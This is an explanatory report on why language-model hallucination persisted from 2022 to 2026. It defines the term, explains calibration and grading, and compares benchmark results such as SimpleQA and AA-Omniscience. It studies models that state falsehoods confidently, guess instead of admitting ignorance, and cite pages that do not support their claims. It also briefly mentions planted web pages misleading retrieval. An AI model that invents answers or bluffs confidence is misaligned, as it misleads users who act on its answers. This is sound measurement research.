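# Why hallucination in language models has persisted, 2022 to 2026

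## What counts as a hallucination and how the rate is calculated

A large language model is a program that generates text one word or word fragment at a time. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on these models. They write fluently on almost any subject, but they also state falsehoods in the same tone they use for facts. Researchers call such a falsehood a hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong dates when OpenAI staff asked it for the birthday of their colleague Adam Kalai.

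Developers have worked to reduce hallucination since 2022, and some kinds have become rare while others have barely declined. Some reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (a method of training by reward) to write out a long chain of thought before answering, did worse than their predecessors. Researchers offer two main explanations for why the problem has lasted. One is that a certain amount of error follows from the way developers build the models. The other is that tests tend to reward guessing, by giving a lucky guess full marks and "I don't know" none. Both explanations rest on measured hallucination rates, which mean little without knowing what researchers counted as a hallucination and what they divided the count by.

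### False, or merely unsupported

A hallucination is a plausible statement, presented as fact, that is false or that the given source does not support. The term acquired these two meanings at different times. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers on summarization then used it for anything in a summary that the original document did not support, even if it was true. Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the term came to cover factual errors as well.

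*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness, which is consistency with a source whether or not the source is true, from factuality, which is agreement with the real world whatever the source says. Two examples from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) show the difference. In the first, a news article reports that the American drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a model's summary says the regulator rejected it. Anyone can catch this error by comparing the summary with the article. The second is a claim that hunters wiped out the "Parisian Tiger" in 1885. No such animal existed, but there is no source article to compare the claim with, so a checker needs to know something about the world.

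The two standards can give opposite verdicts on one sentence. Liu and colleagues imagine a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, a user who asks where Holmes lives, and a model that replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Against the passage this is a hallucination; against the world it is correct. Their remedy is to have the designers of every test declare three things: the reference that settles what is true, the part of it that the model can see, and a rule for which source wins when sources conflict. A claim then comes out as true, false or unknown, and only a false one makes a hallucination. (Researchers on summarization are usually harsher, and count an unsupported addition even when nobody can refute it.)

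The meanings of the older labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have drifted. In a much-cited survey of 2023, an intrinsic hallucination contradicted the source and an extrinsic one went beyond it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark (a standard test) built largely at Meta, redefined "extrinsic" to mean inconsistent with the model's training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures. A reader who sees an "extrinsic hallucination rate" therefore has to check which definition it uses.

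Confabulation is a narrower term than hallucination. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number used to start the model's random sampling of words. When they asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, using identical instructions each time, it sometimes correctly named KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly named KRAS G12D. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, attribute confabulation to the model answering without the knowledge to support its answer. Kalai's three birthdays are an example of confabulation.

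NIST, the US standards agency, uses a broader definition in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). It applies "confabulation" to the whole phenomenon, including output that merely diverges from the prompt, and notes the complaint that "hallucination" makes software sound human. That complaint is fair, but the narrow sense is still more useful because it covers only errors that share a cause and that repeated questioning can often expose.

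### Four hard cases

TruthfulQA, a benchmark from 2022, tests whether models repeat falsehoods that many people believe. Bang and colleagues call such answers failures of factuality, not hallucinations. They define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the user's input or with the training data, and a myth that occurs a thousand times in the training data is consistent with it. Because this definition judges output only against the input and the training data, nobody has to rule on disputed facts, but outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues therefore ask about Wikipedia pages, which they assume every major developer has used, and about things that do not exist, on which no training text can have any information. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, instead checks answers against authoritative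 publications. That seems the better choice for anyone who wants to know whether a claim is true. By that standard the repeated myth is a hallucination, though not a confabulation, since the model tends to give the same wrong answer every time.

People also disagree about whether an outdated answer is a hallucination. Bang and colleagues describe a model whose training data ends in September 2023 and a user who asks, late in 2024, about the latest Summer Olympics. The model answers Tokyo in 2021, which was correct when the data ended but wrong by the time of the question, because Paris had since hosted the Games. They don't count this as a hallucination, partly for the practical reason that newer documents can correct an outdated answer, whereas abstaining prevents an invented one without adding any knowledge. That is a good reason to record the two kinds of error separately, but a weaker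 reason to leave outdated answers out of the count. They also give the reverse case, in which a document places the 2024 Games on Mars and the user asks where the Games took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but unfaithful to the document.

Faulty calculations are harder to classify. Li and Du include reasoning failures among hallucinations, while Farquhar and colleagues separate systematic reasoning failures from confabulation because they attribute them to a different mechanism. For example, models process text in tokens, chunks that often hold several letters, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, attribute miscounted letters to this mismatch rather than to a missing fact. A wrong total stated as fact still meets the definition of a hallucination, but it is a confabulation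 only if the model made it up because it lacked knowledge. Asking the model again gives only a hint of whether it did, since an unreliable procedure may also produce a total that keeps changing.

Liu and colleagues would narrow the term further, reserving "hallucination" for output that reflects a wrong picture of the world and excluding cases in which a model is uncertain but has learned to sound confident. Their formal definition doesn't exclude those cases, because it requires only that the output contain a false claim, and a bluff can contain one too. That is probably for the best, since the people and programs that grade benchmark answers see only the output.

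A model can also cite a real page for a claim that the page does not support. Even if the claim is true, the citation falsely implies that the page backs it. This is a failure of grounding, the support that a document or web page gives to a statement. A checker has to read the page to catch the error, because testing only whether the link works or whether the claim is true will not reveal it.

### How a model is made, and what calibration means

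Developers build a model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, they run a huge body of text through the model and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the word that comes next. OpenAI points out that the text has no labels marking each statement as true or false; the model gets examples of fluent language and has to approximate the general pattern. A pretrained model can continue almost any passage plausibly, but it does not yet behave like an assistant.

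Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers train the model on example conversations, people's ratings of competing responses, and automatic rewards, such as those for correct answers to mathematics problems. During this stage, a model can gain or lose the habit of abstention, which means declining to answer, admitting ignorance or asking for more information.

Whether a model abstains at the right moments depends on its calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its chances of being right. Kalai and colleagues explain calibration with a weather forecaster. At minimum, the average forecast chance of rain should match the share of days on which it rains. Under a stricter standard, the match should hold for each forecast value, so it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Similarly, a well-calibrated model is correct on about 70% of the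 answers to which it assigns 70% confidence.

A well-calibrated model can still give many wrong answers, so measuring hallucination requires counting them. Kalai and colleagues give two extreme examples. A model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while a model that answers every question correctly with 0% confidence never hallucinates but has the worst possible calibration.

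### Who marks the answers

People can label hallucinations by hand, as Farquhar and colleagues did when they marked 150 factual claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people as true or false. Hand labelling does not scale, so Jackson and colleagues, who put 6,000 questions to each of 36 models, used another model to mark the 216,000 answers.

The grading model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each response with a reference answer and grades it correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, the reference answer to a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, is 24.8. A response of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. If the tested model responds that it is not certain without checking a source, the response counts as not attempted. Gemini 2.5 Flash was chosen because its grades agreed best with human grades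 among the models tried.

Bang and colleagues measured how often their grading model, Llama 3.1 70B, made mistakes. It was right 95.6% of the time about whether an answer was correct and 96.7% of the time about whether a response was an abstention. A model had also written the reference answers, and 97.2% of those they checked were correct. With error rates of this size, a gap of two or three points between models scored by different graders may come from the graders. The errors also need not cancel out. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that model judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

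Hedged answers are hard to grade. When Bang and colleagues asked a Claude model about a plant species they had made up, it described the species as a flowering plant native to Mexico and added that this was about all it could confidently provide. The researchers count any such description as a failure to abstain, though a more lenient grader might give some credit for the caution.

### Four measures from three counts

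Once every response has a grade, let C, W and A be the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

- Accuracy = C / (C + W + A)
- Error rate = W / (C + W + A)
- Conditional hallucination rate = W / (W + A)
- Net score = 100 × (C − W) / (C + W + A)

Jackson and colleagues call the conditional rate the "hallucination rate" and the net score the "Omniscience Index". They include partially correct answers in every denominator but count them as neither right nor wrong.

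OpenAI's comparison of two of its smaller reasoning models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how far these measures can diverge. The shares of correct, wrong and abstained answers come from OpenAI, and the last two rows are calculated with the formulas.

| Measure | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini (older) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 52% | 1% |
| Accuracy | 22% | 24% |
| Error rate | 26% | 75% |
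| Conditional hallucination rate | 26 / 78 = 33% | 75 / 76 = 99% |
| Net score | 22 − 26 = −4 | 24 − 75 = −51 |

The older model scores two points higher on accuracy, so a ranking based only on accuracy would put it first. But it also gives nearly three times as many wrong answers, and it almost never abstains when it fails to produce the correct answer.

Each of the other measures has its own weakness. A model that abstained from every question would have an error rate of zero and a net score of zero, better than either model in the table. On Jackson and colleagues' benchmark, it would have ranked fourth of 36. The net score also treats a wrong answer as being as bad as a right answer is good. If a model has probability p of being right, a guess earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is positive only when p exceeds one half. Kalai and colleagues object that no single threshold suits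 every use, since a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up load limit for a lift.

The conditional rate can also mislead because its denominator, the number of questions a model doesn't answer correctly, shrinks as accuracy rises. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 30, its conditional rate is 50%. If its successor gets 80 right, gets 15 wrong and abstains on 5, the conditional rate rises to 75%, even though the successor gives half as many wrong answers.

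Bang and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of attempted answers that are wrong, W / (C + W), where W is the number of wrong answers and C the number of correct ones. On their test of short Wikipedia questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 52.6% correctly and abstained on 4.1%, and they report a hallucination rate of 45%. Artificial Analysis's formula gives a rate of 91% for the same answers.

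### Why figures from different tests do not join up

GPT-4o's measured hallucination rate also varies widely by task. Bang and colleagues report that it hallucinated in 1.5% of summaries on a leaderboard run by the company Vectara, as of December 2024. In their own test of long answers, on average about 29% of its claims lacked support in Wikipedia. It accepted 19% of invented businesses, events and products as real, and 66% of invented species and medicines. These figures are compatible because they count different things (summaries, single claims, whole responses) against different references, and on questions of very different difficulty. Jackson and colleagues, for example, selected questions that current models would find hard, so low scores on that benchmark partly reflect its design. Comparing a 2023 model's figure from one of these tests with a 2026 model's figure from another would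 mostly show the difference between the tests.

A fair comparison across generations needs the same questions, the same grader, the same tools and the same permission to abstain. Tools matter because a model with web search can look up what it would otherwise have to recall. Permission to abstain matters at least as much. Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA again on the two models in the table, this time with GPT-4.1 as grader. Without any instruction about guessing, GPT-5-mini (their name for gpt-5-thinking-mini) got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the other 63.2%. When they told it that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess, it abstained on just 1.5%. Accuracy rose to 21.8%, but the error rate more than tripled, to 76.7%. Jackson and colleagues instruct every model to answer only if it is confident, whereas standard SimpleQA gives no instruction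 about when to answer, so error rates from the two should not be compared directly.

The rerun also shows that exact values can change from one run to the next. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the questions, against 52% in OpenAI's earlier figures, and o4-mini's accuracy was 20.6% instead of 24%. Differences in settings or grading may explain this. The comparison between the models still holds because the large gap in error rates remained, at 20.8% for GPT-5-mini against 76.8% for o4-mini.

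Reusing the same questions may also inflate newer models' scores, because published questions end up in the text on which developers train those models. Bang and colleagues address this by generating 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia for each run, spread evenly over ten levels of difficulty. Across three runs, the results had an average standard deviation of about one percentage point, which suggests that new questions from the same source can replace a fixed list.

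## Errors in answers from memory, 2022 to 2026

A model that answers without documents or web search can draw only on what it retained from training, so confabulation is easiest to observe on questions asked this way. Error rates on these questions have fallen since 2022, though unevenly, as some models learned more facts and others declined to answer more often. On AA-Omniscience, which measures both, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about half of the questions in November 2025. The two highest-scoring models of September 2026 were wrong on about a quarter or fewer.

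### TruthfulQA, GPT-4 and SimpleQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) tested models on 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance. One of the misconceptions it tested is that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" passed. The best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human baseline. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. Lin and colleagues suggest that the larger models had learned to imitate human text better, including the myths in it.

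That result is not a baseline for measuring confabulation, and a model can improve on it by learning which popular beliefs are false without getting any better at admitting when it doesn't know something.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on internal factuality tests that OpenAI designed to be hard for its models. OpenAI kept the questions private, so outsiders could not repeat the tests. On TruthfulQA, the pretrained GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of the gain appeared after post-training on human feedback.

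*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a public benchmark that counts abstentions separately from wrong answers. Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time, and a second person had to reach the same answer independently. Most questions also had to be ones that an OpenAI model had answered wrongly. GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, and abstained on 1.0%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and abstained on 35.0%. The conditional hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among questions a model did not get right, was 98% for GPT-4o and 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So in 2024, models from different developers already differed widely in how often they guessed.

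### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests and risks. The figures are self-reported. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (2025), gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length, answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 40% incorrectly without web access. That is about 17 percentage points more correct answers and 21 points fewer incorrect ones than in GPT-4o's first result.

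OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on prompts typical of real ChatGPT use, with browsing switched on. The faster version, gpt-5-main, made 26% fewer false claims than GPT-4o, and 44% fewer of its responses contained a major factual error. These are relative reductions, and OpenAI chose the prompts and graded the responses with its own model. The results also do not measure memory alone, because the test allowed web access.

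For Google's benchmark, *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions after finding wrong reference answers, near-duplicates and a lopsided choice of topics. Google later reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 54.5% of these correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 72.1%, a substantial gain. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether Gemini 3 Pro abstained on the other 28% or got them wrong, but results on AA-Omniscience suggest that it mostly got them wrong.

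### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience on 16 November 2025. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues calculate that these domains account for 44% of American wages.

An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised some and discarded others. The question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has several possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last changed, because the answer depends on one particular page rather than on knowledge of the subject.

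The grading is strict about precision and lenient about hedging. If a model dates a feature of the NumPy software library to version 1.5 and the reference answer is 1.5.0, the grader marks it wrong. If a model says it does not know who devised the "fake barns" thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the grader records an abstention, even though Ginet is the reference answer. A model can therefore guess without risk of being marked wrong, as long as it first says it does not know.

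Published scores come from a single run through the questions. When Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times, the standard deviation of each model's net score stayed below 0.005, presumably on a scale from −1 to 1. That would be half a point on the published scale of −100 to 100. Random variation is too small to explain the gaps between leading models.

Other biases are harder to rule out. All questions are in English, many sources are American or British, and GPT-5 wrote the questions, which may favour models from the same family. Selecting questions that were hard for the models of 2025 also makes those models look somewhat worse relative to later ones, which were not used in the selection. SimpleQA has the same bias against the models of 2024. Part of the improvement since 2025 may come from this selection.

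Models with older training data are also at a disadvantage. Jackson and colleagues call the effect minimal because fewer than 2% of the questions first became answerable in 2025. But that figure applies only to models whose data run to the end of 2024, and the affected share could be larger for a model whose data end in 2023.

At launch, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but Grok 4's conditional rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. The top model also varied by subject, with Claude 4.1 Opus leading in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Among models with published weights, larger ones were more accurate but did not reliably have lower conditional rates.

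### A year of results

The table covers leading models from November 2025 to November 2026. The words in brackets after a model's name are settings for how much it reasons before answering. "xhigh" is above "high", and "max" is the top setting of Anthropic's models. An asterisk marks a value calculated from the published ones. Error rate is (1 − accuracy) × conditional rate, or accuracy minus net score. Because the published values are rounded, a calculated conditional rate can be off by about four points.

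| Results as of | Test version | Model | Accuracy | Conditional hallucination rate | Error rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | 1 | GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49%* | −10* |
| Mar 2026 | 1 | GPT-5.1 (high) | 38% | 51% | 32%* | 6* |
| Mar 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 56% | 91% | 40%* | 16 |
| Mar 2026 | 1 | Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 46% | 61% | 33%* | 14 |
| Mar 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 22%* | 33 |
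| Apr 2026 | 1 | Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 46%* | 36% | 20%* | 26 |
| Apr 2026 | 1 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 86%* | 37%* | 20 |
| Sep 2026 | 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | 73%* | 24%* | 43 |
| Sep 2026 | 1 | GPT-6 Astra (high) | ≤ 65%* | ≤ 60%* | ≤ 21%* | 44 |
| Nov 2026 | 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 69%* | 22%* | 46 |
| Nov 2026 | 1.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | ≤ 66%* | ≤ 53%* | ≤ 18%* | 48 |
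| Nov 2026 | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59%* | 11% | 5%* | 54 |
| Nov 2026 | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | ≤ 48%* | 4% | 2–4%* | ≤ 46* |

The November 2025 row comes from the launch paper. The March and September rows come from figures that Jackson and colleagues had posted by 4 March and 5 September 2026, respectively. The upper limits come from rankings. For example, GPT-6 Astra was not among the three most accurate entries in September, and the third scored 65%, so GPT-6 Astra scored at most 65%.

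For the April rows, *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article on the model's release, gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a conditional rate of 85.53%, but the accuracy is for the "xhigh" setting and the conditional rate is for "high". The conditional rate is nearly the same at both settings. Jackson and colleagues report a net score of 20 at xhigh, so the model was wrong on 57 − 20 = 37% of all questions, which is 86% of the 43% it did not get right. The release article also gives a conditional rate of 36.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, from which its accuracy can be calculated.

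Published values for the same model vary, so small differences between the rows mean little. GPT-5's accuracy was 39% in November and 40.7% in March, and Grok 4's rose from 39% to 41.4%. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a net score of 13 for a model whose score was 16 by March. The launch announcement gives two conditional rates for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 28% and 26%. The variation does not affect the main comparison, because both pairs of values for GPT-5 give an error rate of about 49%.

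### Knowing more and abstaining more

GPT-5.5 has a higher conditional rate than GPT-5 (86% against 81%), but it gave wrong answers to fewer questions overall (37% against 49%) because it answered more of them correctly. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5 failed to answer 61 correctly and gave wrong answers to 49 of those, while GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43 correctly and gave wrong answers to 37.

The two effects can be separated exactly. Let a be accuracy, h the conditional rate and E = (1 − a) × h the error rate. Between two models, the change in E is the sum of two terms:

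- the knowledge term: −(average h) × (change in a)
- the guessing term: (1 − average a) × (change in h)

| Change of model | Error rate | Knowledge term | Guessing term |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 49% → 37% | −15 points | +3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | 53% → 40% | −15 points | +2 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% → 22% | +0.5 points | −18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.7 | 33% → 20% | +0.4 points | −14 points |
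| Claude 3 Haiku to Claude 4.5 Haiku | 65% → 21% | +2 points | −45 points |

Each of these steps came almost entirely from either more correct answers or more abstention. Google first built a model that answered far more questions correctly than its predecessor but was just as likely to guess when it lacked the answer. It then released a successor with nearly the same accuracy that abstained on many of the questions it would have got wrong. Anthropic's small Haiku models, compared here without extended reasoning, are the clearest case of improvement through abstention alone. Over about a year and a half, their error rate dropped by two thirds even though their accuracy fell from 17% to 14%.

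The split only approximates what changed inside the models. Accuracy includes lucky guesses, so a model that stops guessing becomes less accurate even if it hasn't forgotten anything. As a model learns more, the questions it still misses are harder, and it may be more or less inclined to guess on those. Partial answers also make the guessing term slightly less precise. Even allowing for these problems, the 18-point effect would still be large. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Gemini 3 Pro, while its right answers fell by less than one per 100. Either it chose well when to abstain, or it had learned enough new facts to make up for the correct guesses it gave up.

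Gains from abstaining can also disappear, as they did in OpenAI's models. GPT-5.1 was less accurate than GPT-5 but wrong on only 32% of the questions. GPT-5.2 (xhigh) was then right on 44% and wrong on 45%. The difference in setting explains some of this, since GPT-5.2 at medium effort was right on 38% and wrong on 38%, but that is still a higher error rate than GPT-5.1 had at high effort. GPT-5.5 answered far more questions correctly than GPT-5.1 but also gave more wrong answers. It also gave more wrong answers than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was right on only 20% of the questions and wrong on 30%.

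Few people would prefer GPT-4o on those numbers, because it rarely has the answer. The penalty for a wrong answer can decide which model comes first. Suppose a model earns one point for each right answer and loses λ points for each wrong one. GPT-5.5 then scores 57 − 37λ and Claude Opus 4.7 about 46 − 20λ, so they tie at λ ≈ 0.65. The benchmark sets λ at 1, which puts Opus 4.7 ahead. Jackson and colleagues say that a future version could set it at 0.5, which would put GPT-5.5 ahead. Users have reason to prefer GPT-5.5 if they will check every answer anyway, and Opus 4.7 if they will act on the answers unchecked.

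### When the lowest rate belongs to a model that knows almost nothing

In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest conditional rate on the leaderboard, at 1%. The model is tiny by current standards. The "1B" in its name stands for a billion parameters, the internal numbers that developers adjust in training.

How often MiniCPM5-1B abstained overall depends on its accuracy, which the leaderboard's summary did not include, but models of similar size give a good idea of it. In the March figures, the most accurate model with about a billion parameters, Llama 3.2 1B, answered 7% of the questions correctly. If MiniCPM5-1B did no better, it abstained or answered partially on at least 92% of them, and so avoided errors mainly by not giving full answers.

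A conditional rate cannot support a claim about reliability without an accuracy figure, as the March figures show. Google's Gemma 3 270M, an even smaller model, had a conditional rate of 32%, lower than that of any large model from OpenAI or Google at the time. It was right on 0.9% of the questions and wrong on 32%. Its accuracy and error rate were both lower than GPT-5's, but nobody would conclude that it was the better source of facts.

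A zero on the same leaderboard is even more suspect. In March the headline summary gave Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus a conditional rate of 0%, the best of any model. The data behind the chart had no row for either model, and at launch Claude 4.1 Opus had a rate of 48%. The website most likely displayed missing values as zero.

### The new question set of October 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis revised the question set. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm removed the 600 questions it had published with version 1 and those that no longer distinguished between models. It also added new questions, corrected ambiguous or faulty ones, and changed the grading model from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-5.6 Luna. Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

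Removing easy questions lowers a model's accuracy even though the model is the same. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20, removing 30 of the questions it got right lowers its accuracy from 60% to 43% (30 of 70). Its error rate rises from 20% to 29%, and its net score falls from 40 to 14. Its conditional rate stays at 50% because that rate counts only the questions the model did not get right, although the new questions and the new grader can still change it.

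Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* notes that most models score lower on the new version. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher, with its accuracy rising from 67% to 68% and its net score from 43 to 46 at the same maximum-effort setting. Nothing suggests that the model improved in those weeks; more likely, the new questions or the new grader happened to suit it. A chart that joined September's top score of 44 to November's 54 would be misleading, because the scores come from different versions of the test.

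Artificial Analysis again published some of the questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, which confirms that the public sample is representative. The comparison was made when the new version launched, so it cannot yet show whether developers train on the public questions.

### Gemini 4 Carbon and the 4.2% figure

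On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed two Google models with the lowest conditional rates, Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Twelve days later, Voss (2026) reported 4.2% for Carbon in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, attributing the figure to a 7 November update of the same benchmark.

The two names were most likely mixed up, since 4.2% rounds to Argon's published 4%. The figure could also be Carbon's error rate as a share of all questions. Carbon's net score of 54 and conditional rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 4.3% to 4.8% incorrectly. An error rate of 4.2% is just below that range and would give a conditional rate of about 10%, not 11%. Alternatively, Artificial Analysis may have revised Carbon's result between 1 and 7 November, and only its figures for 7 November could settle the matter.

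The article is a weak source for the number. Voss also writes that a Grok model "hallucinated on roughly 22%" of the questions, but on the April leaderboard, 22% was the conditional rate of a Grok 4.20 model, not its error rate.

Artificial Analysis's summary does not give Argon's accuracy, but the rankings suggest an upper limit. Argon was not among the top three on net score, so if the firm ranked it on that measure, it scored no higher than Claude Fable 5.1's 46. With a conditional rate of 4%, its accuracy could then be at most about 48%, and it must have abstained or answered partially on at least half of the questions. Voss describes 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If this refers to Argon, its accuracy was between 45% and 48%.

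If Voss's threshold applies to Argon, its results are unlike MiniCPM5-1B's. Argon would answer nearly half of the expert questions correctly and about 2% incorrectly, a combination that no 2025 model in the table matches. Carbon is less cautious, and its accuracy is about ten points or more higher. Claude Fable 5.1 is less cautious still, with 68% right and 22% wrong. By the λ calculation, Carbon scores higher than Fable 5.1 once the penalty for a wrong answer is a little more than half the credit for a right one.

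## Errors in summaries, web-search answers and citations

Many chatbots now search the web or read a supplied document before they answer, so their users depend less on what the model learned in training. Searching has nearly eliminated errors on short questions whose answers are easy to find online. It has helped less with long, cited answers, in which a model may link to a real page for a claim that the page does not contain.

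### How retrieval works and which errors it leaves

Engineers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The software first turns the user's question into one or more search queries, which the model itself often writes. A search engine returns the best-matching documents, and the software puts the most relevant passages in the model's prompt with the question. The model then writes an answer from those passages, usually with links to them. The model itself is unchanged, but it now has to take facts from the prompt instead of recalling them.

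Answering from a web page is far easier when one sentence contains the answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports SimpleQA accuracy with web search of 95.1% for gpt-5-thinking and 90% for a search version of GPT-4o. OpenAI reported 55% for gpt-5-thinking from memory. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, so the benchmark can measure little further progress by models that can search.

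Each step of retrieval can still fail. A search for a children's dose of a medicine may return a page about adults, and the model may then give the adult dose. The page may also be false. *New sources of inaccuracy* lists conflicting sources and deliberately planted pages among the weaknesses of retrieval, and describes Google's AI treating an April Fools' joke as fact. An answer that repeats such a page is faithful to its source but false. Fan and colleagues therefore count retrieval errors separately from hallucinations, although the user gets a wrong answer either way.

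A model can find the right document and still answer incorrectly. It can misread the document, for instance by reversing who sued whom, or give an exact date where the document gives only a year. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models still frequently contradict relevant documents or add information the documents don't support.

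Specialist products have the same problem. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools that use retrieval. Retrieval is hard in law because a case that matches the wording of a question may come from the wrong jurisdiction, or a later court may have overruled it.

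Chatbots also do badly at identifying where a text came from. Periodista Digital's *Científicos desarrollan métodos para que la IA deje de inventarse citas* (2025) reports a Columbia University test in which eight chatbots had to identify the sources of quotations. More than 60% of the answers were wrong. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity, which searches the web, to 94% for Grok 3.

### Vectara's leaderboard and FACTS Grounding

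Summarization tests leave out the search step, since the model receives the right document and only has to keep to it. The best-known test comes from Vectara, which sells retrieval software and has run a public leaderboard since 2023. Every model summarizes the same documents, and HHEM, a smaller model that Vectara trained to detect hallucinations, compares each summary with its document. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that HHEM flags.

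In the first edition of Vectara's leaderboard, in November 2023, GPT-4 had a hallucination rate of 3% and Google's Palm-Chat had one of 27%. By December 2024, GPT-4o had reached 1.5%. In between, Vectara had started a new leaderboard with a new detector, HHEM 2.1, which it said was better than GPT-4 at finding hallucinations. Part of the difference between 3% and 1.5% may therefore come from the detector. The fall from 27% to 1.5% is too large for the change of detector to explain, though it compares models from different companies.

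The leading models eventually scored so close together that the test could hardly distinguish them, and Vectara gives this as a reason for replacing its documents. Plushcap's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard* reports that the collection grew from 1,000 articles to more than 7,700, including complex texts on law, medicine and finance. AI CERTs' *Generative AI Hallucination Tracker Reaches New Milestone* reports that some documents run to 32,000 tokens. It gives Gemini 3 Pro a hallucination rate of 13.6% on the new documents and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, the lowest rate at 3.3%.

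These higher rates do not show that models became worse at summarizing, because a longer summary has more chances to contain an unsupported statement, and one is enough for the whole summary to count as a hallucination. Suppose each statement has a 0.3% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. A summary of five statements would then have a 1.5% chance of containing at least one unsupported statement, and a summary of 50 statements would have a 14% chance. These figures happen to be close to GPT-4o's old rate and Gemini 3 Pro's new one, so greater length alone could produce a gap of that size.

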